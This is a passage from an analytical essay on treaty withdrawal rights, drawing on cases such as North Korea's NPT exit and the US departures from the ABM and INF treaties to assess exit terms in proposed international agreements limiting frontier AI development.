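In the first case, no permanent bargain is possible, because the state wants at least 24 and the neighbour will pay at most 22. A right to leave makes a bargain barely possible. In the second case, a permanent bargain was already possible, and the right to leave reduces the gain the two sides can share from 16 to 12.9.

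Which of the two theories is right therefore depends on what happens in an emergency. A right to withdraw helps if the programme would be worth more to its owner in an emergency than its absence would be to everyone else. The opposite may often be true of nuclear weapons and frontier AI, because a state that resumes its programme in a crisis may endanger many others. Those other states have good reason to offer more for a promise that holds in a crisis.

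### How states have left

States withdraw from treaties more often than is commonly thought. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though these involved only 191 of the treaties. In some cases, the state was only replacing an old agreement with a newer one. Withdrawals from major arms treaties are much less common. According to Finke, no state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, and only North Korea has used the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

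North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year the United States promised North Korea two civilian reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme. The right to leave was thus valuable as a threat, which Helfer identifies as one of the main uses of exit. The withdrawal clause made the threat credible by giving the other side a deadline.

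On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty after all, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued that it had already served almost all of its notice period in 1993 and did not need to give further notice. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council the next month for breaking its inspection agreement. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal.

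North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it had kept a reactor, used fuel and trained staff. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues observe that these did not stop the programme. The case shows that a determined government can almost ignore a notice period, and that resuming can take years even when the means survive.

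The United States has left two arms treaties with Moscow. It gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and left in June 2002, so that it could build defences against missiles from smaller hostile states. Workers began building an interceptor site in Alaska within days of the exit, and the first interceptor was in place about two years later. Washington faced no sanctions, but it lost restraint that Russia might otherwise have shown. The day after the exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear warheads that had never taken effect.

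The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of violating it, gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. It could do so because it already had similar missiles on its ships, which the treaty allowed. It took years longer to get such missiles ready for use on land. A state that expects to value its right to resume may prepare best by running a permitted programme that uses the same skills.

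In 2025 five European states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention because they feared Russia, which had never joined. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Anti-personnel mines are cheap and simple to make, so the six months' notice made up most of the delay. If rebuilding took no time, the state in the example would keep 16.7 of its 20.

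Because Ukraine was at war with Russia, it could not complete a withdrawal until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. Russia had similarly suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, in 2023. A strict exit clause may therefore lead a state to stop complying without formally leaving, which leaves other members less certain about its plans.

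These cases are a selective sample. Most of the governments that withdrew had the means to resume their programmes, or needed very little to do so. States that had lost their engineers and factories had no reason to withdraw, so the record cannot show how many would have liked to.

### Exit terms in drafts of AI treaties

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues borrows the language of extraordinary events and supreme interests, but attaches much stricter terms. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the other members' supervision. If it tries to build superintelligence after it leaves, the members may still take action against it, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

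*Article XV* is an earlier version, from September 2025, with essentially the same terms, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The accompanying *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the text as an illustration by people who are not experts in international law.

If replacing the chips and factories took six years after the notice ended, the state in the example would keep 1.6 of its 20, before any sanctions or attack. Even that is probably too high, because the draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A departing state would also lose the computers it used for ordinary, permitted AI. In the emergency, a programme arriving seven years late would be worth 8.2, so the state would never leave if those computers were worth more to it than that. A state that signs on these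 terms should value its promise as permanent renunciation and ask for close to the full 20.

Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could lead others to leave and race. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would make renunciation harder to reverse, but a partner could also use the switch against a member that had complied with the agreement.

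These terms would leave the two leaders, the United States and China, with a real option to resume and most other members with almost none. Both would be first members of the council that governs the agreement, and either could resist the seizure of its chips far more easily than a middle-sized state could. Harsh terms may also encourage cheating. Helfer warns that if a treaty is too difficult to leave, states may break it when compliance becomes burdensome. Under this draft, a government would have to surrender its chips before leaving openly, but could keep them by cheating until someone found out.

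Finke proposes a much looser arrangement that limits computing power for training and lets members leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Finke chose it so that members could respond if an outsider obtained enough chips for a large training run and began building a data centre. States left the landmine convention for a similar reason, in response to a country that had never joined.

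A limit on training need not involve dismantling anything, so members could keep their data centres to run existing systems. If a state could train a frontier model within a year of its notice expiring, it would keep 12.4 of the 20 and give up only 7.6. But its rivals could do the same, so each would have reason to offer less in return for the other's promise.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was relatively successful. But that treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because any party could end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

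Finke's agreement would also last only five years at first. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An end date lets every member leave without claiming an emergency. Finke warns that AI developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last years preparing to expand. A state that did the same would regain its option to resume just as its preparations made that option more valuable, so the other members should pay for only five years of restraint.
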